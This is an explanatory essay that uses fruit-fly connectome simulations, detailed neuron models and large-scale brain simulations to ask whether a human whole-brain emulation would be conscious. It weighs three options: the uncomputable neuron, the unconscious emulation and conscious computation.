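# Would an emulation of a human brain be conscious? The argument from simulated neurons and its three options

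## The argument from the fruit fly and the three options it leaves

Whole-brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. It raises the old philosophical question of whether a machine that reproduced everything a person's brain does would also have that person's experience, or any experience at all. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but an argument that starts from much smaller brains already narrows the answers to roughly three.

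In September 2026 Google Research and its partners released a map of the male fruit fly's brain and main nerve cord, about 166,000 neurons. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, recounts that within weeks hobbyists had put simulated fly brains into hundreds of demonstrations, including video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, warns that none of this amounts to an uploaded fly or a conscious one. Still, if a computer can reproduce what a fly's neurons do, it is hard to see why it couldn't do the same for a person's.

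### Neurons, computation and experience

A neuron is a cell that handles electrical signals. In the textbook picture, it adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold and then fires, sending a brief pulse called a spike down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. To turn this map into a working brain model, researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and a computer solves them step by step through time, representing the voltages and spikes as numbers.

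Something is computable if a digital computer could work it out step by step, to any desired accuracy, given enough time and memory. The definition sets no limit on how much time and memory that takes, which will matter later. Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs at a stated level of detail. A good brain emulation behaves as the person might well have behaved, with the same memories, habits and kinds of mistake, but it can't be expected to match every spike because neurons are noisy.

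Being conscious here means having experience. As Chalmers (2014) puts it in *Mind Uploading*, there is something it is like to be you when you see, hear or feel. This is different from being intelligent or being able to reflect on yourself. Chalmers sorts theories of consciousness into two camps. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, meaning what brings a state about and what it goes on to cause, whatever the system is made of. Biological theorists hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Two more specific views matter for the argument. Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living brains that computation alone does not supply.

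### The argument step by step

1. A computer can, in principle, reproduce what a fruit fly's neurons do.
2. Human neurons are cells of the same general kind. They are more elaborate and far more numerous, but they run on the same sort of chemistry and electricity.
3. So a computer can, in principle, reproduce what a human neuron does.
4. A human brain is a great many neurons acting on one another, and what a person says and does comes out of that interaction.
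5. So a computer that reproduced all the neurons and all their connections, with a real or simulated body attached, would talk and act as the person does.
6. This emulation either has experience or has none.

The first step is a claim about what is possible in principle, and present fly models support it only in part because they leave out a great deal. The argument depends more on the second step. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes each neuron as in principle unique, because each has its own arrangement of ion channels (the molecules that produce its electrical signals), and notes that simple models fail badly for some neurons. Since neurons aren't interchangeable, "the same general kind" has to mean that human neurons differ from fly neurons in the number and arrangement of their parts, and contain no part whose workings can't be calculated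 at all. If that's right, the remaining difference is one of quantity, though it is enormous. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the human brain about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times the fly's count.

The fourth step looks too simple, since brains also contain hormones and many cells that are not neurons. The argument can adopt Chalmers's stipulation that a perfect upload also duplicates the brain's non-neural and subneural components, so far as they are relevant. Those components are also chemical, so a reason to think them computable or uncomputable would be much like the reason for neurons.

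The fly is new to the argument, but the reasoning is older. The excerpt from Chalmers's 2010 essay on the singularity contains all three outcomes. He imagines replacing each neuron with a computational element and grants that this would be impossible if a neuron's behaviour were noncomputable. He then assumes that it is possible and asks whether the result would be conscious. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply to the physicist Roger Penrose, Aaronson sets out the related idea that silicon could presumably do whatever "wetware" does. Another version starts from physics. If everything in the world is physical and every physical process is computable, then a computer could simulate a person. The fly argument makes a weaker assumption about physics, since only the parts that matter to neurons have to be computable. But it also relies on an induction from simple nervous systems to complicated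 ones, which could fail.

Some people are already trying to put the argument into practice. Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup with its own virtual fly, plans to simulate a mouse next and then a human. According to Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, the company believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious.

### Why there seem to be only three options

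The three options come from asking whether some computation can reproduce everything relevant that human neurons do and, if it can, whether the resulting emulation has experience.

If the answer to the first question is no, human neurons do something relevant that no computation reproduces (the uncomputable-neuron option). If the first answer is yes and the second is no, the emulation behaves like a conscious person but has no experience (the unconscious-emulation option). If both answers are yes, running the right numerical computation is enough for experience (the conscious-computation option).

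The three options would cover every possibility if each only answered two yes-or-no questions. As worded, each claims a little more than that, which leaves gaps between them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?*, raises the worry that the truth about consciousness may be neither functionalist nor biological but some view no one has thought of yet. Even then the emulation would be conscious or not, so the unknown view would fall under one of the options if they were stated as plain yes-or-no answers.

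"Uncomputable" is easily confused with "very hard to compute". *Is the mind a program?* says a practical brain program must be simple enough to run on an ordinary computer on Earth, must not depend on the lower-level details it leaves out, and must capture every detail of the person's conscious experience. Suppose no program meets all three conditions because every molecule turns out to matter. The emulation is then intractable, meaning that it is computable but only with more time or memory than anyone could have. That would be a serious problem for Eon Systems, but it wouldn't support the uncomputable-neuron option, because we could still ask whether an emulation nobody could ever run would be conscious. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* draws a similar line between a "practical" claim about programs that real computers could run and a "theoretical"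 claim about a simulation perfect down to the atoms. The fly argument needs only the theoretical kind of simulation.

Missing data are a separate problem. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but, as Mineault explains, it lacks their exact strength and delay and the electrical properties of the cells. Nobody has made these measurements yet, but a computer could use them if it had them. More generally, when biologists discover a further complication inside the neuron, the right conclusion is usually that the simulation has to be finer-grained, as *It’s time to say goodbye to functionally equivalent* concludes.

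These objections are easy to confuse. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, for example, told Wright that the human connectome is too complex for a computer ever to simulate fully, because synapses are always changing. He also called it "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system. The first objection is about intractability and leaves all three options open, while the second favours the unconscious-emulation option. Kirkpatrick (2025) comes closer to defending the uncomputable neuron by claiming that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. Kirkpatrick also claims, correctly, that neurons do more complex things than transistors, but this doesn't show that neurons are uncomputable, since computers routinely simulate things more complicated than a transistor.

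A second gap is vagueness. Webb doubts that sentience is binary. He thinks humans have it, rocks don't, cats mostly do, and ants are only slightly more sentient than rocks. If he is right, the sixth step is too simple, because an emulation might be a borderline case of consciousness. I think this gap is real but smaller than it looks. Webb's scale runs from simple creatures to complicated ones, and the emulation copies a wide-awake adult human, who is at the top. For the emulation to be borderline, experience would have to depend on several things, only some of which survive the move to a computer. That's possible, but the difficulty of placing ants on the scale is no reason to believe it.

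Illusionism is harder to place among the three options. It holds that experience in the strong sense, a private inner quality over and above anything the brain does, doesn't exist, and that we should instead explain why people are so sure they have it. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish. On this view, neither the emulation nor the person it copies has such experience. Illusionists therefore fit the wording of the unconscious-emulation option but reject its claim that the emulation lacks something the person has. If "conscious" means only what illusionists accept, such as noticing, remembering and reporting, then the emulation is as conscious as anyone, and illusionists are much closer to the conscious-computation option.

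The last gap is between the computation and the machine that runs it. If the emulation is conscious, that might be because of the computation it performs or because of something physical in the chips that run it. Under integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a physical system's causal power over itself, two machines can run the same program and differ in experience. Someone who holds that theory could answer yes to both questions and still deny that running the right computation is enough for consciousness.

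### An unconscious emulation is not a zombie

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. An unconscious emulation would be much less exotic, because it would share the person's behaviour and, at some level of detail, the organisation of their brain, but would physically be a computer. Chalmers draws the same distinction when he compares uploading with teleportation. A teleporter's copy keeps the physical organisation of the original, while an upload keeps only the functional organisation, in a different material.

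Whether zombies are possible is therefore a separate question from whether an emulation would be conscious. A biological naturalist can hold that zombies are impossible, because anything with a living brain's physical properties has whatever those properties produce, and still expect the emulation to be unconscious. Chalmers, the philosopher best known for defending the possibility of zombies, thinks a good enough emulation would be conscious. So showing that zombies are absurd does not refute the unconscious-emulation option.

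That option also has an awkward consequence, because the emulation would complain of toothache and insist that it was conscious without experiencing anything. One commenter under the LessWrong post expects that if copying a brain removed consciousness by leaving out something vital, what was left of the person would notice. Another replies that some patients with brain damage can't recognise their own deficits even when shown proof. The first commenter grants that the person might not notice, but would still expect them to become much worse at writing philosophy papers about consciousness. The patients show that sincere reports can be wrong, but their brains are damaged, and the emulation is assumed to reproduce a healthy one.

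### From one new material to any material

If an emulation on silicon chips were conscious, brains would not be the only things that can have experience. That would be an important result, but it would show only that a second material works. Similarly, a metal heart valve proves that a valve needn't be made of flesh, but this doesn't mean a paper valve would work.

Substrate independence is the claim that a mind can exist in different materials if the right organisation is kept, and one conscious computer would be enough to support it. Computational functionalism is a much stronger claim, because it covers anything that runs the computation, however slow or oddly built. Inferring it from a single conscious emulation requires the further premise that the chips contributed nothing to its consciousness except the computation they ran. Chalmers argues for a similar claim, that systems with the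 same pattern of causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of. But his claim concerns causes inside the system, and one of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether a program reproduces a brain's causes or only calculates what they would have done.

### How philosophers divide

The PhilPapers Survey, which polls academic philosophers, last ran in October and November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. Each figure below is the percentage of respondents to a question who accepted or leaned towards the given answer.

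| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Digital emulation replaces your brain | survival 27.5, death 54.2, other 18.4 |
| A teletransporter rebuilds you from new matter | survival 35.2, death 40.1, other 24.8 |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | accept 39.2, reject 26.8 |
| Are some current (2020) AI systems conscious? | accept 3.4, reject 82.4 |
| Are some flies conscious? | accept 34.5, reject 38.4 |

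Someone can think that the emulation would be fully conscious but would be somebody else, and that the original person has died, so the first row doesn't show a majority for the unconscious emulation. A teletransporter produces a living human being whose consciousness few people would question, yet 40.1% call it death. The figure for uploading is about 14 points higher. Some of that difference presumably reflects doubt about whether a computer could be conscious, though fewer people answered the uploading question and the comparison is rough. *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post on the results, reports a weak positive correlation between expecting to survive uploading and expecting consciousness in future AI systems.

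On consciousness, 33.0% favoured functionalism, 22.0% dualism (experience is something beyond the physical) and 13.3% the identity theory (experiences are brain states). Only 4.5% chose eliminativism, the listed answer closest to illusionism. On zombies, 24.4% thought them possible, and 52.9% thought them either inconceivable or conceivable but impossible. That majority is well above the share of functionalists, so a fair number of philosophers probably believe that an exact physical copy of a person would have to be conscious but aren't committed to believing the same of an emulation. The survey had no question about whether an emulation would be conscious. The closest item was the row on consciousness in future AI systems, which about a third of respondents neither accepted nor rejected.

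## The simulated fruit fly brain

The argument's first step is that a computer can, in principle, reproduce what a fruit fly's neurons do. The main evidence is the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which combines a wiring map of a fly's brain with a very simple equation for each neuron. The model predicts a good deal about how flies feed and groom, and several of the "virtual flies" that have since attracted attention are built on it.

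### From a wiring map to a running model

The map came from FlyWire, a project to chart the brain of one adult female fly. Mineault explains that researchers make such a map by staining the brain with heavy metals, slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the first version. According to FlyWire, the finished map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues used an earlier release with 127,400 neurons.

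In the model, the strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it. A neuron that makes 100 synapses onto another affects it ten times as strongly as one that makes 10.

The model also specifies whether each connection makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). This depends largely on which chemical, or neurotransmitter, the sending neuron releases. A machine-learning program predicts the neurotransmitter from the microscope images. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, the model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory, and otherwise as excitatory.

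This rule is least reliable for glutamate, which about 24% of the neurons appear to use and which can excite or inhibit other neurons in flies. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory instead, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

### One neuron, step by step

Every neuron in the model follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. This is the textbook neuron with a leak added, so that its voltage drifts back towards a resting value when the inputs stop. Two equations describe it:

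dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the push from other neurons, also in mV. In the first equation, v moves towards V₀ + g at a pace set by T, which is 20 milliseconds (ms) when calculated from the paper's figures. In the second, g fades towards zero at a pace set by τ, which is 5 ms.

A neuron fires when v reaches −45 mV. Its v then returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms, and its g returns to zero. The signal reaches the neurons it connects to 1.8 ms after it fires. In each of them, g rises by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two neurons, or falls by that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory.

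Suppose neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest, and one spike from A takes effect at 0 ms and another at 5 ms. Each spike adds 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV to B's g. In each 1 ms step of the calculation, v changes by (g − (v + 52)) / 20, and g loses a fifth of its value. In the first step, v rises by 27.5 / 20, or about 1.4 mV.

| Time (ms) | Push g (mV) | Voltage v (mV) | |
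|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | first spike takes effect |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 3 | 14.1 | −48.8 | |
| 4 | 11.3 | −48.3 | |
| 5 | 36.5 | −47.9 | second spike takes effect |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 | |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 | |
| 8 | 0 | −44.3, then −52.0 | B fires and resets |

The first spike alone would have left B more than 2 mV short of its threshold. A would need roughly 160 synapses onto B to make it fire with a single spike.

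A computer does this for all 127,400 neurons, taking about five minutes per simulated second on one processor thread. The researchers took almost every number in the equations from earlier work on flies. They adjusted only the 0.275 mV per synapse, setting it so that a strong sugar signal would make one motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They did not train the model on any behaviour.

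### What the model predicted

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and found that MN9 fired too. This depended on the real wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations instead of all 100.

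The researchers had set the model's one free parameter using MN9's response to sugar, so tests on other neurons in living flies were more informative. For these tests they used optogenetics, a technique in which biologists engineer chosen neurons to fire, or fall silent, when light shines on them.

In the largest test, researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time. The model predicted that activating 11 of them would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of those did.

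The model's predictions about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e are better evidence that it can lead to new findings. Earlier work had linked these neurons to an attraction to mildly salty food. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar solution, and the researchers then found both effects in real flies.

They also tested the model on a separate circuit, for grooming. Sensory neurons in a fly's antennae respond to movement and can make the fly clean its antennae with its front legs. Two groups of these neurons connect to the same cell, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, though the map alone might suggest that both would. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that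 inhibit the cell, which cancels much of the group's own effect.

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions across both circuits, and 91% were correct. Press reports often give a higher figure. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* says the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, and Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* quotes an Eon Systems announcement that gives the same figure. The 95% may come from the test of 106 neuron types, in which the model's predictions were correct for 101.

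That test probably overstates the model's accuracy, however, because only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. The model did better, finding 10 of the 14 with one false alarm. Its accuracy on the remaining 58 predictions was 84%, which is probably a fairer summary. Even this figure comes from two reflexes that biologists already understood well, and most of the predictions concern whether a particular neuron responds or matters for a reflex. It doesn't measure the share of a fly's behaviour that the model reproduces.

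Some of the failures had informative causes. A neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. In real flies, Phantom probably inhibits a second neuron that would otherwise suppress the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something drives it, so the second neuron is not suppressing the circuit and inhibiting it changes nothing.

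The model also did not predict the importance of a neuron type called Usnea. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When they disrupted a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, flies responded as if Usnea had been silenced.

Results from the fly's visual system are more mixed. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes 50 models that Srinivas Turaga's team built from a connectome and trained to detect motion. The models' activity agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 earlier studies. But Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin compared connectome-based predictions with recordings from a wider range of visual neurons and found that the two often differed in detail. Neurons with similar connections didn't necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares such models to a pointillist painting, which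 is recognisable from a distance, though you learn little by staring at one dot.

### Giving the model a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly. It walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder, described it as the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims and lets readers see which parts of the behaviour came from the brain model.

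The system combined the brain model by Shiu and colleagues with NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchanged signals every 15 ms. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activated the matching sensory neurons, the brain model calculated its response, and a few of its output neurons then influenced the body. The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 controlled steering, oDN1 controlled forward speed, MN9 started feeding, and others started grooming.

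The brain model sent only a few signals, and separate controllers turned these into coordinated movement of the six legs. Developers had trained the controllers to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon's team chose by hand how much a given firing rate should affect, say, turning speed. They also fed in activity from a model of the fly's visual system, but they call this "decorative" because it had little influence on what the virtual fly did.

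Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but everything that turns the simulated brain's output into movement came from somewhere other than the fly's brain.

In a real fly, much of that work happens in the nerve cord, which the FlyWire brain map doesn't include. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord, published in June 2026, suggests that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many behaviours. So Eon's software stood in for an important part of the nervous system. Eon also used only a handful of neurons to carry signals down from the brain, while a real fly has over 1,000.

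Turaga told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to the body in this way. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two colleagues at the University of Washington tested a similar worry with a deliberately absurd model. They connected the connectome of a worm, which has only 302 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly's body. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements, and the result walked much like a real fly.

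The worm experiment shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a faithful brain model, because training can supply whatever the model lacks. It's less clear how closely the experiment matches Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same kind of training, deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, the ability to walk came from outside the connectome.

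The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests running the same virtual fly with a randomly wired brain, which would be a good control. The brain model alone has passed a version of this test, since shuffling its connections stopped MN9 from responding to sugar. Turaga complained that Eon hadn't published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the brain of the fly in the video was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agrees with the critics. He told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

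### The male connectome and the video games

The map of the male fly that appeared in September 2026 fills the largest gap in FlyWire's brain map because it includes the nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented the map in *Cell*. An earlier version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), gives the exact count as 166,691 neurons, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) puts the number of synaptic connections at 125 million. With this map, a simulated signal can travel from the eyes through the brain to the motor neurons that would move the fly's muscles, so a simulation no longer has to control a virtual body through a few neurons in the brain.

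Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes how hobbyists connected the new map to Doom, Super Mario 64, Beat Saber and Minecraft. In the programmer Alex Wormuth's Doom version, each frame of the game becomes input to the model's light-sensing neurons, and activity elsewhere in the model triggers movement, turning and shooting.

Wormuth also tried to make the model learn. When the player's character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the part of the brain that real flies use to learn associations. According to the Russian games site Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, Wormuth warns that there is no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed tests of whether it could form a conditioned reflex.

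Leong thinks the games help to validate the map's practical value. The games do show that the data are easy to download and run, but a game can appear to be controlled by a fly's brain when most of the skill comes from elsewhere. Mineault looked for the source code behind the demonstrations and concluded that most of those he could find don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. What a real fly senses affects how it moves, and its movement changes what it senses next. To show that a model does the same, one would have to show that its wiring turns incoming signals into suitable actions.

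The Beat Saber player fails this test. Its author says that it is overtrained on one song and doesn't work on others, and it makes little use of its visual input, so it has in effect learned a sequence of moves. In other projects, programmers added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome. That network could probably learn the game from many kinds of input, much as in the worm experiment. Others trained the connections themselves, and Mineault says that the fly's wiring is then "beside the point". He regards getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem.

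One hobbyist project comes closer. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a model with all 166,700 neurons and the settings of Shiu and colleagues, which receives images from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. Motion sensors on the machine send signals back to the neurons that handle balance and leg position. The page says the Doom and Mario systems lack this feedback. That seems a little harsh, since turning in a game does change the next image, but those systems receive no signals about their own movement.

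Even so, the walking machine's legs don't move as a fly's would. The program reduces the activity of the model's leg neurons to two numbers, the speeds of the left and right sides, and the mechanism produces the steps. The signals complete a loop, but this doesn't show that the simulated nerve cord can coordinate walking.

### What the models leave out

The fly models leave out many things that real neurons do, and some of the omissions would matter a great deal for an emulation.

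The most obvious omission is plasticity, the way connections change with experience. A connectome records a single moment. The model by Shiu and colleagues keeps its connection strengths fixed, so it can't learn. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that plasticity is "what makes a brain a brain". An emulation of a person that couldn't form memories would soon behave very differently from the original.

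The models also mostly leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. A hungry fly and a full fly can have the same wiring but react differently to the same drop of sugar, partly because their neuromodulators differ. The model has no hunger, arousal or other internal state. It treats dopamine and serotonin neurons as if they simply excited their neighbours, which Shiu and colleagues acknowledge is a poor approximation.

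The FlyWire map also lacks gap junctions, which aren't visible in the images it was built from. Gap junctions let current pass directly between neurons, without a chemical messenger. The neuroscientist Eve Marder points out that two cells can be connected by both gap junctions and chemical synapses, so a map of chemical synapses alone may miss many parallel routes through the same circuit.

The model gives every neuron the same threshold, leak and timing, but real neurons differ in these respects, and some never fire spikes. The model also treats each neuron as a single point, although a signal that arrives at the tip of a long branch may have a different effect from one that arrives near the cell body. Because of these simplifications, Shiu and colleagues don't trust the model's exact firing rates and rely mainly on comparisons, such as whether MN9 fires less when bitter neurons fire more.

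### How far this supports the first step

The model's success is surprising given how crude it is. It suggests that in the feeding and grooming circuits, much of what a neuron contributes depends on which neurons it connects to and how strongly. The result also isn't especially sensitive to the model's one adjustable number. The model was still right about 88% of the time when that number was raised by 30%, and about 85% of the time when it was lowered by 30%.

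But this is well short of an emulated fly. An emulation would have to learn, get hungry, court, escape from predators and walk using its own nerve cord, all roughly as a particular fly would. No existing model comes close. So the claim that a computer can reproduce everything relevant in a fly's neurons is still partly an extrapolation from two tractable circuits.

The extrapolation seems reasonable to me, because the known omissions are missing data and finer detail, neither of which makes a neuron uncomputable. Programmers can already write equations for gap junctions and rules for changing connections, as in Wormuth's attempt to simulate learning.

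In any case, the simulated fly can't show whether an emulation would have experiences. Philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey were almost evenly divided over whether some flies are conscious, and flies can't report any experiences they have. If living flies have none, even a perfect emulation of one would have none to reproduce. If they do have experiences, we would still need a reason to think the emulation has them too, and its ability to find a virtual banana isn't one.

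## From a fly neuron to a human brain

The fly model treats every neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a fixed threshold. Human neurons do much more than that, some of which biologists discovered only recently. If any of it couldn't be computed, the inference from fly to human would already fail for a single neuron. So far, the discoveries mean that simulating a neuron takes more computation, but they give no reason to think it can't be done.

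### What a better neuron model adds

In the fly model, the programmer decides that a neuron fires at −45 mV and then resets. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who studied the giant nerve fibre of the squid, published equations in which a spike follows from the movement of charged atoms through the cell's membrane. The main one is:

C dV/dt = I − G₁m³h(V − E₁) − G₂n⁴(V − E₂) − G₃(V − E₃)

Here V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the incoming current. The other terms are currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each G is the greatest conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which the current stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open. Each has its own equation. For m, it is:

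dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

where α and β are the rates at which closed gates open and open gates close at a given voltage.

A sodium channel behaves as if it had three such gates, which must all be open at once, so m appears cubed. If each gate is open 5% of the time, all three are open together about 0.01% of the time. If each is open 50% of the time, all three are open together 12.5% of the time, a thousand times as often. A modest rise in voltage therefore lets in sodium, which raises the voltage further and opens more gates, so the voltage shoots up. Within about a millisecond, h falls and the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops again. The threshold and the pause after a spike both follow from the equations and don't have to be added by hand.

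A computer solves these four equations in small time steps, just as it solves the fly model's two. To represent a neuron's shape as well, modellers divide its branches into compartments, give each one its own voltage and channels, and let current flow between neighbours. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) notes that such a model may have thousands of compartments. Modellers can often merge many of them, and the error grows only gradually as they merge more.

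### Human dendrites and exclusive-or

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues recorded from dendrites in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found electrical spikes, carried largely by calcium, that arise in the dendrite itself. Unusually, these spikes were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and they shrank as the input grew.

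A single dendrite whose response shrinks once its input passes a certain strength could compute "exclusive or", which means responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. One input brings the dendrite near its peak response, and two push it past the peak. A neuron that merely adds its inputs can't compute "exclusive or". Suppose the inputs contribute a and b, and the neuron fires when their total exceeds a threshold t. It must stay silent with no input, so t can't be negative. It must fire for each input alone, so a and b are both greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the neuron fires when both inputs arrive.

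Gidon and colleagues recorded the odd spikes in living tissue, but they demonstrated exclusive-or in a computer model of the cell, so the result doesn't support the uncomputable-neuron option. Exclusive-or is one of the simplest operations on a digital chip, and a few adding neurons in two layers can also perform it. The result does show that a brain model with one point per neuron may leave out calculations that human neurons carry out in their branches.

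### How large a network matches one neuron?

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tried to measure how complicated a neuron is. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed compartment model of a neuron from a rat's cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks, made of layers of simple adding units, to predict to the nearest millisecond when the model neuron would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the model well.

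Much of this depth came from one kind of molecule, the NMDA receptor, whose effect on a dendrite depends on the dendrite's voltage. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it.

Later work suggests that the number of layers matters less than it seemed. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2024) matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier networks needed millions. Their model has branches and slowly fading internal memories, as a neuron does. The earlier networks needed many layers partly because their design was general-purpose and not specialised for neurons. However, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2024) used a similar method and found that human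 neurons were harder to match than rat neurons, mainly because of their larger, more branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors.

These comparisons could not have shown that a neuron is uncomputable, because the "neuron" in each was itself a computer program. The more important question is whether detailed programs behave like living cells. Linssen and Koene describe compartment models as "highly successful in predicting biological firing activity", but that success concerns electrical responses over short periods. A human neuron also grows, learns and switches genes on and off over a lifetime.

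### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Asimov Press reports that the model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which took about ten hours. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, which spent much of the time waiting for messages from one another. The researchers estimated the wiring by scanning one author's brain with MRI, which can't show individual neurons. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, roughly a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

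A group led from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany wants to simulate the human cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, on JUPITER, one of Europe's largest supercomputers. In the technical paper behind the plan, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a network of 230 million neurons on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, and calculated that one nearly 90 times larger should be possible on JUPITER. Tangermann makes a stronger claim in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writing that the team had shown that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER.

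They based their estimates for larger machines partly on test runs in which four processes each built their own share of a huge network and the rest was never built. These tests show how much memory the full network would need and how long it would take to build, but no signals pass through it. The network they simulated had random wiring. The same paper also describes a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons. Simulating one second of its activity took about 15 seconds.

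Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran what appears to be the largest brain simulation so far, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, both of which match common estimates for the human brain.

| | Fudan | Golosio and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 230 million (20 billion projected) | 86 billion |
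| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 2.6 trillion (100 trillion projected) | 100 trillion |
| Hardware | 14,012 GPUs | 1,024 GPUs | 11.2 million processor cores |
| Wiring | estimated from MRI | random | MRI between regions, random in detail |

CerebroSim uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like the fly simulation. Its wiring is much cruder, because nobody has a human connectome. Feng and colleagues divided the cortex into 18,432 small blocks and used brain scans to estimate how strongly each block connects to the others. The cortex has 16 billion neurons, so each block contains nearly 870,000 on average. Within the limits set by these estimates, the program chose the strength and delay of each synapse at random.

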